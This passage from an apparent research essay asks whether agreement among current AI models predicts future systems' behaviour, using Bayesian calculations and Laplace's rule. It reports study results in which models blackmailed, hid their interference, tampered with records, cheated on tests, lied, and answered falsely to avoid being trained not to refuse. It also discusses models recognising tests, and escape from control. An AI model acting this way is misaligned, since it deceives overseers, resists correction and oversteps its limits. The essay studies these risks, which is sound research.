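Nine models gave 2.2 effective votes. By the same formula, ten would also give about 2.2, and no number of models with the same correlation, *φ*, could give more than 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different families helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to check product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and about 2.6 effective votes overall.

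These counts depend on what one measures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two votes when judged only on whether each answer was right or wrong. The figure rose to between four and six and a half under a measure of how varied the errors were, which accounted for the specific wrong answer each model gave. None of these studies measured flattery or blackmail, and models might differ more in character than in their mistakes on language tests.

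Kohli's results also support Dethier's point that closely related sources can still be informative. His panel's majority verdict was right 72% of the time overall and 91% of the time when all nine models agreed. Unanimity was therefore good evidence, though much weaker than unanimity among nine independent judges of the same quality, who would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

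### A calculation with three hypotheses

A small calculation shows how agreement among ten models can affect a forecast about a system outside the sampled region. It uses three hypotheses, each with a made-up starting probability.

- Universal, 0.2: every system flatters, including future ones.
- Regional, 0.3: every system in the sampled region flatters, and the future system has a one-half chance of doing so.
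- No pattern, 0.5: each system, present or future, has its own independent one-half chance of flattering.

Before any tests, the probability that the future system flatters is 0.2 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.5 × ½, which is 0.60. Then researchers test models from the region and all of them flatter. The universal and regional hypotheses both made this certain. With ten models, the no-pattern hypothesis gave it a chance of 1 in 1,024. After *n* agreeing models, the probability for the future system is:

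(0.35 + 0.25 / 2ⁿ) / (0.5 + 0.5 / 2ⁿ)

| Agreeing models | Universal | Regional | No pattern | Next model in the region flatters | Future system flatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

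Agreement among ten models makes it almost certain that the next model of the same sort will flatter, but it raises the forecast for the future system only from 0.60 to about 0.70. All of that rise comes from eliminating the no-pattern hypothesis. Further agreement doesn't change the forecast, because the two remaining hypotheses predict the same results, so their odds stay at the initial 2 to 3 even after a hundred models.

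Agreement among ten models gives a likelihood ratio of 1.55 for "the future system flatters" over "it does not", and no number of further models in the region could raise it above 1.56. In Dethier's example, a single unreliable climate model gave a ratio of 1.5.

Myrvold's formula shows why it is a mistake to treat the ten results as independent evidence. Taken alone, one present model's flattery is 1.15 times as probable if the future system flatters as if it does not. A forecaster who assumed independence would multiply 1.15 by itself ten times, get a factor of about 4, and put the probability that the future system flatters at 0.86. With a hundred models, the factor would be more than a million. The S terms cancel nearly all of this increase, because the regional hypothesis can explain why a hundred present models flatter even if the future system does not.

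The calculation so far overstates the evidence, because the no-pattern hypothesis treats ten models as ten separate coin tosses. If they are worth only about 2.2 tosses, as Kohli's figures would suggest, the chance that they would all agree by coincidence is roughly 1 in 5, and the forecast rises only to about 0.66, close to what two independent models would give. This conversion is rough, because Kohli's formula was designed for averages of votes, but it gives an idea of how much the overlap could weaken the evidence.

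With these starting probabilities, the strong reading of the argument, that agreement is no evidence about systems outside the region, is false. Agreement raises the forecast by ten percentage points, which could matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for a flattering system. The weak reading still holds, because the future system still has a 30% chance of not flattering, and agreement within the region can never reduce that chance further.

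Two changes to the numbers could make the strong reading correct. One is to give the universal hypothesis no chance, which is hard to justify for a property whose causes nobody fully understands. The other is to change what the regional hypothesis implies about the future system. Suppose we think models flatter only because of human raters, and the future system will have none. Under the regional hypothesis, that system's chance of flattering might then be well below one half. If it is exactly one sixth, the forecast is 0.50 both before and after the tests. If it is below one sixth, agreement lowers the forecast, because each flattering model makes us more confident that raters are the cause. The strong reading can therefore be right, but only for someone who already knows a good deal about the causes.

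### What an exception does

Disagreement within the sample has a much larger effect. If ten models flatter and the eleventh does not, the universal hypothesis is false, and so is the regional one as worded here. That leaves only the no-pattern hypothesis, and the forecast for the future system falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

GPT-5 was the counterexample in the comparison of six leading models under pressure. Its results refuted the claim that no leading model withholds its reasoning, but not the claim that most do not. Someone could still defend a narrower hypothesis that excludes GPT-5, but they would need to explain what makes GPT-5 different, and that explanation would be more useful for forecasting than the five agreeing results.

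A model outside the sampled region is more informative still, even when it agrees. Suppose that after ten flattering models, researchers test an eleventh from outside the region, perhaps one that a small laboratory trained in an unusual way. Suppose also that, if the regional hypothesis is true, this model has an independent one-half chance of flattering. If it flatters, the probability of the universal hypothesis rises from 0.40 to 0.57, and the forecast for another system outside the region rises from 0.70 to 0.79. Ninety more flattering models from inside the region would have moved that forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers who want their findings to apply to future systems should therefore spend more time studying unusual models, even small or commercially useless ones.

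### Hume and Goodman

A critic could reply that this is only the problem of induction. David Hume argued that no number of past cases can prove that future cases will resemble them, and that defending such reasoning by its past success is circular. If the argument about agreement is only a version of Hume's, it counts just as much against expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow, and nobody should change a forecast because of it.

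Nelson Goodman's "grue" example strengthens the objection. Something is grue if it is green and has been examined before some future date, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. The regional hypothesis can look just as contrived, since "flatters if built by present methods, and otherwise might not" also fits all the evidence and has a convenient boundary just beyond it.

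The best reply comes from John Norton's material theory of induction, which he set out in 2003. Norton holds that facts about the subject matter, rather than a general rule, justify inferring "all" from "some". A chemist who has measured the melting point of a few samples of bismuth can infer the melting point of all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. The same inference about wax is poor, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Critics reasonably ask how we came to know such facts without more induction. The dispute about AI does not depend on the answer, because both sides trust ordinary induction and disagree only about how far it can be extended in this case.

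In most respects, AI systems look more like wax than bismuth. "AI system" covers whatever developers decide to build, and their methods have changed within the last few years. There is also direct evidence that changes in training can remove a property that earlier models shared. Anthropic's later Claude models stopped blackmailing on the test where nearly all of the earlier models had done it at least once. There is no comparable evidence about the color of emeralds, and no one is trying to change it, whereas developers do try to change how their models behave.

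The calculation also treats the two cases differently. A regional hypothesis should start with a very low probability if its boundary was invented for the sake of argument. If it starts at 0.01 and the universal hypothesis stays at 0.2, enough agreeing models raise the forecast to about 0.98, and the argument about agreement has almost no force. The argument has force only where there is reason to think the boundary affects the property. A grue-like boundary such as a new name gives no such reason, but learning without human raters does, at least for flattery.

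### Whether simplicity favours the universal hypothesis

The other objection is that, since the evidence fits both hypotheses, we should prefer the simpler one. "All systems flatter" is shorter than "all systems in this region flatter, and others may not", and scientists generally don't add exceptions without evidence for them.

This has some force, and the calculation can include it. Suppose we prefer simplicity and so start the universal hypothesis at 0.4 and the regional one at 0.1. Ten agreeing models then raise the forecast from 0.70 to 0.90, but the odds between the two hypotheses are 4 to 1 both before and after the tests. The extra confidence came from the preference for simplicity. That preference is therefore a linking assumption of the kind premise 4 requires, and anyone who uses it has to defend it.

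Preferring the hypothesis that is shorter to state is hard to defend in general, partly because a short statement can require complicated causes to make it true. If models flatter because raters reward them for it, that one ordinary cause explains all ten results and gives a reason to expect flattery only in systems trained that way. For every possible system to flatter, there would have to be either a much more general cause or many different causes with the same effect. The universal hypothesis may well be the more complicated one once the causes it requires are included.

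The universal hypothesis also claims more. It implies that every system in the region flatters, so it can never be more probable than that narrower claim. In the calculation, the universal hypothesis starts at 0.2 and the narrower claim at 0.5. A forecaster needs the universal hypothesis only to predict how systems very different from the present ones will behave, and that is the part of it nobody has tested.

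Norton thinks that successful appeals to simplicity in science are really appeals to background facts. "All samples melt at the same temperature" is an equally simple claim about bismuth and wax, but it is true only of bismuth. For AI systems, the relevant background facts include how often earlier findings of agreement still held after developers changed their methods.

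## How past agreements fared when new models arrived

AI developers release new models every few months, so researchers have had many chances to check whether later models shared what earlier ones had in common. Each check is a kind of hold-out test, in which researchers predict how models left out of an analysis will behave and then check the prediction. Few of the cases below were planned as tests. Usually someone reported that the current models agreed on something, and later models turned out either to fit that pattern or to break it.

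### Puzzles that nearly every model failed

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that people find fairly easy and AI systems have found hard. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025) introduced the second version in *ARC-AGI-2*. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two tries. The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%, among reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic and programs written specially for ARC contests. By February 2026, the best score was 84.6%.

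The third version replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published it in March 2026. People could solve every game, while the best AI score was 0.50% after the foundation recalculated it in April. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

No single change explains both jumps. In its review of 2025, written before the 84.6% score, the foundation singled out refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and revises it. In the third version, some of the difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with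 another harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The claim that models fail these games was therefore partly about models in a particular harness, and most descriptions of design space don't include the harness.

Anyone who took either agreement as a forecast for later models was wrong within a year. But low scores on a new test are the kind of agreement that people should least expect to last. The designers looked for puzzles that existing systems could not solve, and once the test was published, developers could work on solving them. The first jump also did not depend on a wholly new kind of system, since the best systems of May 2025 already spent extra compute on reasoning before they answered.

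### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022, a public contest offered prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One of them, hindsight neglect, gives the odds and payoffs of a bet and asks whether it was worth taking. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, but in the question that follows, a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Larger models judged the bet by its outcome more often than smaller ones did.

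The contest's models came from several developers and had up to 280 billion weights. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, published in 2022 before the contest's final report, Wei and colleagues tried the same tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion weights and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest one. On four others, it kept falling.

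Wei and colleagues suggest that each of the six tasks contains an easier task that distracts models from the real one. In the betting questions, the easier task is to notice who won. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does only the easier task and scores worse than guessing, while a large enough model can do the real one. On this account, performance declines and then recovers as models get larger. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had also reversed the decline on hindsight neglect.

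The contest's models agreed on the direction of change for all eleven tasks, and that agreement gave no way to predict which declines would reverse. Four of the declines continued in PaLM, but most did not. Google had finished PaLM before the contest opened and had not trained it to do well on these tasks, so the change came from scale alone.

Inverse scaling has since reappeared in another form. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer. Claude models, for example, grew more distracted by irrelevant details in simple counting questions. Longer reasoning also helped end the earlier agreement on ARC-AGI, so the same change can remove one shared weakness and expose another.

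### Blackmail disappears from one test

In 2025, nearly all models blackmailed someone at least once on a test that Anthropic used. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not done so on that test. Anthropic's findings about the cause are more useful for forecasting than the new score.

Anthropic reran a small version of its older, mostly chat-based training on a smaller model to see whether more of it would have reduced misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and stopped falling early in the run. So a forecaster who expected blackmail to persist under the old kind of training, even with much more of it, would have been right. Anthropic got rid of the behaviour by changing the kind of training, a change that a regional hypothesis allows for.

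A model that scores zero on a blackmail test may have become unlikely to blackmail in a wide range of situations, including ones that nobody has tried, or it may have become better at recognising the test. In the 2025 study, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the scenario real and in 6.5% of those where it judged it a test.

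In an experiment that Lynch and colleagues describe, researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents being tested, then ran the original blackmail scenario again. The blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so recognising the test had been responsible for some of the good score. But 7% is far below the rates of most models in the 2025 study, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. The effect of recognising the test could be larger than the experiment found, because the researchers may not have suppressed all of the model's awareness of being tested, or smaller, because interfering with a network can change its behaviour in unrelated ways.

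Scores can also depend heavily on wording. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated tasks with two tools that could each do the job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warned against the harmful tool and explained its consequences, but the safe one kept returning errors while the pressure to finish grew. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time. Giving that tool a harmless-sounding name, without changing its function or the warnings, raised the figure to 59.3%. Training o4-mini to avoid alarming names could therefore cut the first score a great deal without much changing what the model is willing to do.

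### Newer models in new scenarios

The best check on a disposition is to look for it in situations the developer did not train for. Lynch and colleagues did this with 14 models released since the blackmail study, though they looked for other kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead has overruled the agent. In another, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy the company's records in a way that would hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an agent finds that its company has made a false safety claim, and the company's leaders tell it to drop the matter.

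The table shows one model from each of the six developers, with the number of runs out of 20 in which it misbehaved.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment without permission | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
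| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 17 | 0 |

A model's behaviour in one scenario is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment less than any other model in the table, but it tampered with records in nearly every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not in the table, never tampered with the records but interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs.

How much the models agree again depends on how the property is worded. All twelve models in the laboratory scenario interfered at least once, and ten did so in at least a quarter of their runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did in 200 runs between them. As with GPT-5's withheld reasoning, a sample without these two models would have shown perfect agreement on not hiding interference.

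In a fourth experiment, models from one company agreed with each other but not with models from other companies. The researchers showed models transcripts in which another AI refused an instruction, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always "no", but some prompts added that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models then answered wrongly in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for models from four other developers. When the prompt attached that consequence to a "yes" instead, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. However, the transcripts all showed a Claude model refusing for reasons that Claude models tend to care about, such as opposition to mass surveillance. Other companies' models might have made the same error if the transcripts had involved other concerns.

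Even the token limit per answer affected these scores. The measured error rate for Opus 4.8 was 50.0% with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 74.4% with 32,000, because the lower limit had cut off some answers before the model reached its verdict. Testing an old model under one limit and a new model under the other could therefore show a change in behaviour that never happened.

These results show that good behaviour on the blackmail test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. They do not show that newer models are worse than older ones, or that the fix for blackmail failed, because the researchers did not run the sixteen models from 2025 through the new scenarios. The researchers also developed the scenarios by repeatedly testing them on a few models and adjusting them, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the laboratory case. The sample is also small. A model that never misbehaves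 in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 16%, by the formula the study uses for its error bars.

### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

The closest thing to a proper hold-out test concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw makes it misbehave in other ways. For example, a model trained on flattering business advice may become more deceptive. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can predict such effects before fine-tuning the model.

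They used 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, though they did not train every model on every dataset. They measured each kind by asking the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. A misbehaviour counted as emerging if its increase was statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning usually causes in the same model. The forecaster had to give the probability of this in advance.

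The researchers developed their method on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest: Qwen3.6-27B, Nemotron-3 Super, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B. They also held out nine datasets, so every test case combined an unseen model with unseen data. Misbehaviour emerged in 95 of the 426 cases.

Their method starts with an AI system that reads the dataset and reports on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second system rates how coherently the data push towards each misbehaviour. A simple formula, logistic regression, then combines four numbers:

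- the rating for the misbehaviour in question
- the highest rating for any misbehaviour
- how often this misbehaviour emerged in the weaker models
- how often the new model shows it before fine-tuning

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The method scored 0.801. On a set with equal numbers of both outcomes, its yes-or-no predictions were right 69.7% of the time.

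Chen and colleagues then repeated the exercise with randomly chosen models and datasets held out. Across 200 random splits, the median AUROC was 0.82, and a cross-validation that held out every model and dataset in turn gave 0.801. Predicting the strongest models was about as easy as predicting randomly chosen ones. This is good evidence that some findings carry over from weaker models to stronger ones.

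### What the weaker models' agreement added

One of the study's baselines relies on agreement alone, predicting misbehaviour if it emerged in more than half of the weaker models that had the same fine-tuning. The researchers' method beat this majority vote on all three measures, even though only the vote could use weaker models' results on the dataset in question. AUROC is a little unfair to the vote, since a yes-or-no answer cannot rank one likely case above another, but the vote also lost on accuracy.

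Results from weaker models did help when a forecaster could combine them with other information. Three leading language models had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64 when they made forecasts without such results, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they could also see what had happened to weaker models on the same data. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model they saw, and after about seven, further models made the forecasts slightly worse. This pattern is expected if models overlap as much as Kohli's count of effective votes suggests.

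The study also compared its simple formula with more flexible methods, including small neural networks. On new datasets but familiar weak models, the best flexible method reached an AUROC of 0.95, and the simple formula 0.92. On the stronger models, the flexible methods scored between 0.74 and 0.77, and the simple formula 0.79. The first comparison used only three datasets, so the size of the drop means little, but the change of order matters because choosing the method that fitted the weak models best would have led to worse forecasts for the stronger ones. The researchers avoided this by leaving out each of the 12 weaker models in turn and choosing the method that best predicted the missing one.

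The test is weaker evidence about future systems in general than its success might suggest. Three of the method's four numbers don't depend on the model being forecast, and the researchers describe the method as mostly an estimate of how dangerous a dataset is. The tendency of certain data to corrupt models carried over, but differences between models were harder to predict. When the researchers divided up the variation in outcomes among the weaker models, the dataset accounted for 33% and the model for 19%. Another 40% was left over, a mix of random noise and unusual reactions by particular models to particular data.

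The held-out models were also closely related to the others. The 12 weaker models include two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 and one each of Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3 Super. On the capability index used to divide them, the weaker models scored from 9 to 23 and the stronger ones from about 24 to 37. All of them went through the same kind of supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. The five held-out models therefore lay outside the tested part of the design space in capability but not in fine-tuning. The researchers say that reinforcement learning and other training methods remain untested.

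### Behaviour that later models shared

The finding of emergent misalignment carried over to a newer model. Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025, after fine-tuning models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws. The models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two months later. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on ten datasets, each with a different flaw, such as invented medical statistics or needless refusals to answer history questions. Each dataset most increased the misbehaviour it was built to teach, but also made other kinds more common.

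The effect persisted when the model changed and when the type of flaw varied widely. But most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice answers, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for how a model behaves in open conversation. The method that produces the effect, supervised fine-tuning on flawed examples, also stayed the same throughout.

Fixes for alignment failures can also carry over to other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were designed for. This tested only whether the methods transfer to larger models, which were not necessarily newer or trained differently.

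It is doubtful that agreements last until developers work to break them, because there are few cases and one is an exception. ARC-AGI scores rose after the puzzles became a public target, and blackmail disappeared after Anthropic changed its training in response. Emergent misalignment recurred in a model trained without any known attempt to prevent it. The inverse-scaling tasks are the exception, because the trend reversed on six of them in a model that Google had already trained.

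### Why nobody knows the rate of reversal

Nobody can estimate how often agreements break by counting the cases above, because those cases are famous, and a reversal helps make a finding famous. Suppose 100 agreements were tested on new models, 90 held and ten broke, and people are nine times as likely to remember one that broke. Half of the remembered cases would then be reversals, although the true rate is 10%. Findings that hold up attract less notice. For instance, developers routinely predict the training loss of large models from smaller runs, but successful predictions rarely make the news.

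Selection also affects which findings get reported. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" and to produce results vivid enough to make the risk feel real. This is a legitimate reason to run an experiment, and it does not make the results false. But a scenario chosen for being striking may be unusual in other ways, including how easily developers can train the behaviour away.

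A fair count of how many agreements lasted would begin before the new models exist. Researchers would list every agreement that met some rule, such as all those reported at one conference in a given year, and record the exact wording, the models tested and the settings. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as a reversal.

When new models arrived, the researchers would rerun each test unchanged. They would also run fresh versions that developers had not seen, to catch models that had only learned the old test. They would run the old models on the fresh versions too, so that they did not mistake a harder test for a worse model. They would publish every result, including the unremarkable ones.

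They would also need to record how each new model differed from the old ones. A count that mixes slightly larger versions of existing models with systems trained in a new way would mostly reflect the larger versions, because there are more of them. Closely related models and findings should not count as separate cases. Estimating a reversal rate to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred independent cases, and AI may not yet have gone through enough real changes of method to supply them. Using the resulting rate as a forecast would still assume that the next change will be like the earlier ones.

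## Whether future systems belong to the same population

The first linking assumption is that future systems will be drawn from the same population researchers have already sampled, so a forecaster can treat the next system like the last ten.

Probability theory has an exact version of this idea, called exchangeability. A forecaster treats results as exchangeable when she gives every ordering of them the same probability. With three models, for example, she must think it as likely that only the first won't flatter as that only the last won't. The order in which the models arrive then makes no difference to her forecast. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s and treated it as a judgement the forecaster makes about the cases.

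A forecaster can check whether she regards eleven systems as exchangeable by supposing that exactly one of them does not flatter, without knowing which. If she regards them as exchangeable, she will give each a 1 in 11 chance of being the exception. That seems about right for eleven ordinary language models. But if developers trained the eleventh by a new method without human raters, most people would suspect that one first, which means they don't regard it as exchangeable with the rest.

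### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century what a run of agreeing cases implies about the next one. Suppose every system has the same unknown probability, *p*, of flattering, and that before any tests every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. If *n* models then all flatter, high values of *p* become more likely, and the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)*p*ⁿ. The chance that the next system flatters is the average of *p* under that density:

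∫₀¹ *p* × (*n* + 1)*p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Ten agreeing models out of ten give 11/12, or about 0.92.

A different prior changes this figure, but its effect shrinks as more models are tested. A forecaster who starts as if she had already seen four models flatter and four not gets 0.75 after ten agreeing models. After a hundred, she gets 0.95, compared with 0.99 under the uniform prior. Overlap between models also changes the figure. If ten models are worth only about 2.2 separate tests, as Kohli's count suggests, the rule gives roughly 0.76.

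No amount of data can correct a mistaken judgement of exchangeability. The forecaster made that judgement at the start, when she gave every system, built or unbuilt, the same *p*. The earlier calculation with three hypotheses allowed a system outside the region to have its own chance of flattering, and its forecast was only 0.70 after ten models agreed.

Laplace did not think the rule could replace knowledge of causes. He applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident.

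### Developers who remove the limits

Thane Ruthenis argues in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that present systems do not belong to the same population as the future systems people fear. In his view, language models are safe because they cannot plot in private and steer the world towards their goals as humans can, but this inability also keeps them from doing the most valuable work. Developers want that work done, so they are looking for ways to remove the limit, and if they succeed, they will also remove what makes the models safe.

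If he is right, the problem is more serious than future systems simply being new. Ten lorries that cross a bridge safely are poor evidence about the eleventh if the haulier sends a heavier one each time. Developers likewise choose each new design partly because it overcomes some limitation of the last one, so the order in which models arrive is informative. This most weakens reassuring findings that depend on models being unable to do something. It matters less for findings about flattery, which does not seem to depend on such a limitation.

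Some of the essay's forecasts now look doubtful. Ruthenis expected that developers could make language models a thousand times larger with 2023 training methods without giving them agency, and that such models would never make great scientific discoveries on their own. By 2025, nearly all leading models had blackmailed somebody at least once in Anthropic's test. In November 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described a model that, after an upgrade, began answering long-standing questions in mathematics one after another.

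Ruthenis could fairly reply that training methods have changed since 2023, because developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning. But then some of the systems people still call language models belong to one of his classes and some to the other, and he gives no way to tell which change in training moves a system between them. In her review, printed below the essay, Vanessa Kosoy similarly found it unclear what counts as a language model and which kinds of fine-tuning the essay's claims allow for.

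Kosoy agrees that findings need not carry over from one kind of AI to another, but thinks Ruthenis overstates his case. A network that learns to predict text written by people who make decisions might come to make decisions itself, so nobody can assume that language models will stay harmless or never become AGI.

She wants researchers to use theory, rather than loose analogies and trend lines, to learn from present systems. In her own theory, three conditions together make a catastrophe possible. The AI has a goal too complex to specify reliably. It must make decisions in situations that developers cannot imitate well in training and where a mistake could be catastrophic. The task requires enough ability that the AI could plausibly make such a mistake. No system met all three conditions when she wrote.

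Kosoy's approach is more useful than a simple division into two classes because researchers can use it to decide which evidence to look for. If a model behaves well while pursuing a complex goal in a setting developers can simulate, that is evidence about her first condition but little evidence about the second.

### A sample that moves with the frontier

The case for continuity relies on predicting only one generation ahead. Developers test each generation of models, fix the problems they find and use the results to predict the next. Because the tested systems always include the newest ones, the next system is never far outside the range already tested.

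Leike takes this view in *Alignment is not solved*. He expects AI systems that can do alignment research as well as people to arrive through "a bunch of incremental improvements", so safeguards can develop alongside them. He also thinks people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to work on aligning its successors.

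In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly rejects the picture of a "seed" AI whose good motives have to survive its growth into something vastly more intelligent than people. If each generation of AI is safe enough to help with the next, no single generation has to go through all of that growth.

The recent growth of reinforcement learning is a partial test of this view. Leike reports that some of the first models to receive a lot of it behaved worryingly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its successor o3 often lied. Early in 2025, he was nervous enough about this behavior to write an internal memo. Later that year, the new models scored much better, and he says the memo "didn't age well".

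This is good evidence that developers can repair some failures, but poor evidence that present and future systems are exchangeable. Behaviour changed when the method changed, and for a while it got worse. It improved because people could see the failures and survive them while they worked on a fix.

### How small steps add up

Laplace's rule also applies to a series of steps. If a property has survived *n* changes of generation, and the forecaster regards all the changes as exchangeable, the chance that it survives the next *m* is:

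(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After ten successes, the chance of surviving one more change is 0.92, but the chance of surviving eleven more is 0.5. Seeing the first five of those eleven succeed would allow a better forecast, but that evidence doesn't exist yet. Continuity is therefore a good reason to keep testing systems as they develop, but it only weakly supports claims about systems many generations away.

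Repairing lost safety properties makes harm less likely, as long as developers notice the losses. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of losing some safety property, and developers catch and fix 90% of the losses before any harm results. The chance of getting through 20 generations without harm is then 82%. If developers catch only half of the losses, it is 36%.

There are reasons to expect the catch rate to fall. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects present methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the failures so far have been easy to detect because the models wrote down their bad reasoning where people could read it.

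Hubinger also explains how a smooth increase in a model's ability could change what kind of system developers get. On his account, a language model can portray many characters, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that do well at the task. A weak model portrays a superintelligent AI badly, so training favours cruder characters, such as the AIs of popular fiction. As the model improves, its superintelligent characters start to outperform the cruder ones, and training favours them instead. Some of these may be misaligned and good at hiding it.

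A small improvement on a developer's chart can also have large effects. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly supports the continuity view, since he attributes modern AI's intelligence mostly to a single process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. OpenAI tracks that process by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. But it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

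### When the first failure is the costly one

Testing one generation before building the next works only if people can recover from the failures. Carlsmith calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives an AI a real chance of escaping human control. Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs, where it has no such chance, but they cannot find out how it behaves on dangerous ones without giving it that chance. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Success the first time is some evidence that the approach works, but developers face the same problem each time an AI moves to new dangerous inputs.

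He uses American football fans to show when such an inference is easy. Suppose an AI has never met a Miami Dolphins fan, and its developers want to be sure it will not press a forbidden button when it does. They can leave fans of the Jets, Patriots and Bills out of its training and see how it behaves when it first meets them. If it leaves the button alone each time, and is not trying to mislead its developers, there is no special reason to expect it to press the button when it meets Dolphins fans.

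The example works because nobody thinks a person's team has anything to do with the button, so the groups of fans are exchangeable. But dangerous inputs differ from safe ones in a way that could give an AI a reason to misbehave. Carlsmith acknowledges that success on many kinds of safe input may therefore miss what matters about dangerous ones. Developers can try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to escape, but a capable one may recognize the deception.

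Carlsmith recommends that developers avoid increasing an AI's abilities at the same time as they first give it dangerous options. He argues by analogy that it is safer to give a kind person a chance to rob you if you haven't first given them an intelligence-enhancing drug. The advice becomes harder to follow as systems improve, because a more capable AI finds dangerous options in more situations, so developers can run fewer safe tests.

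A forecast also needs to be more certain when the stakes are higher. A probability of 0.92 leaves a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong. That risk may be acceptable for flattery, where an error means a disappointing product that the company can fix. It is far too high for a system that could escape control, and under Laplace's rule it would take 998 agreeing cases to reduce it to 1 in 1,000. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

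### What later models inherit

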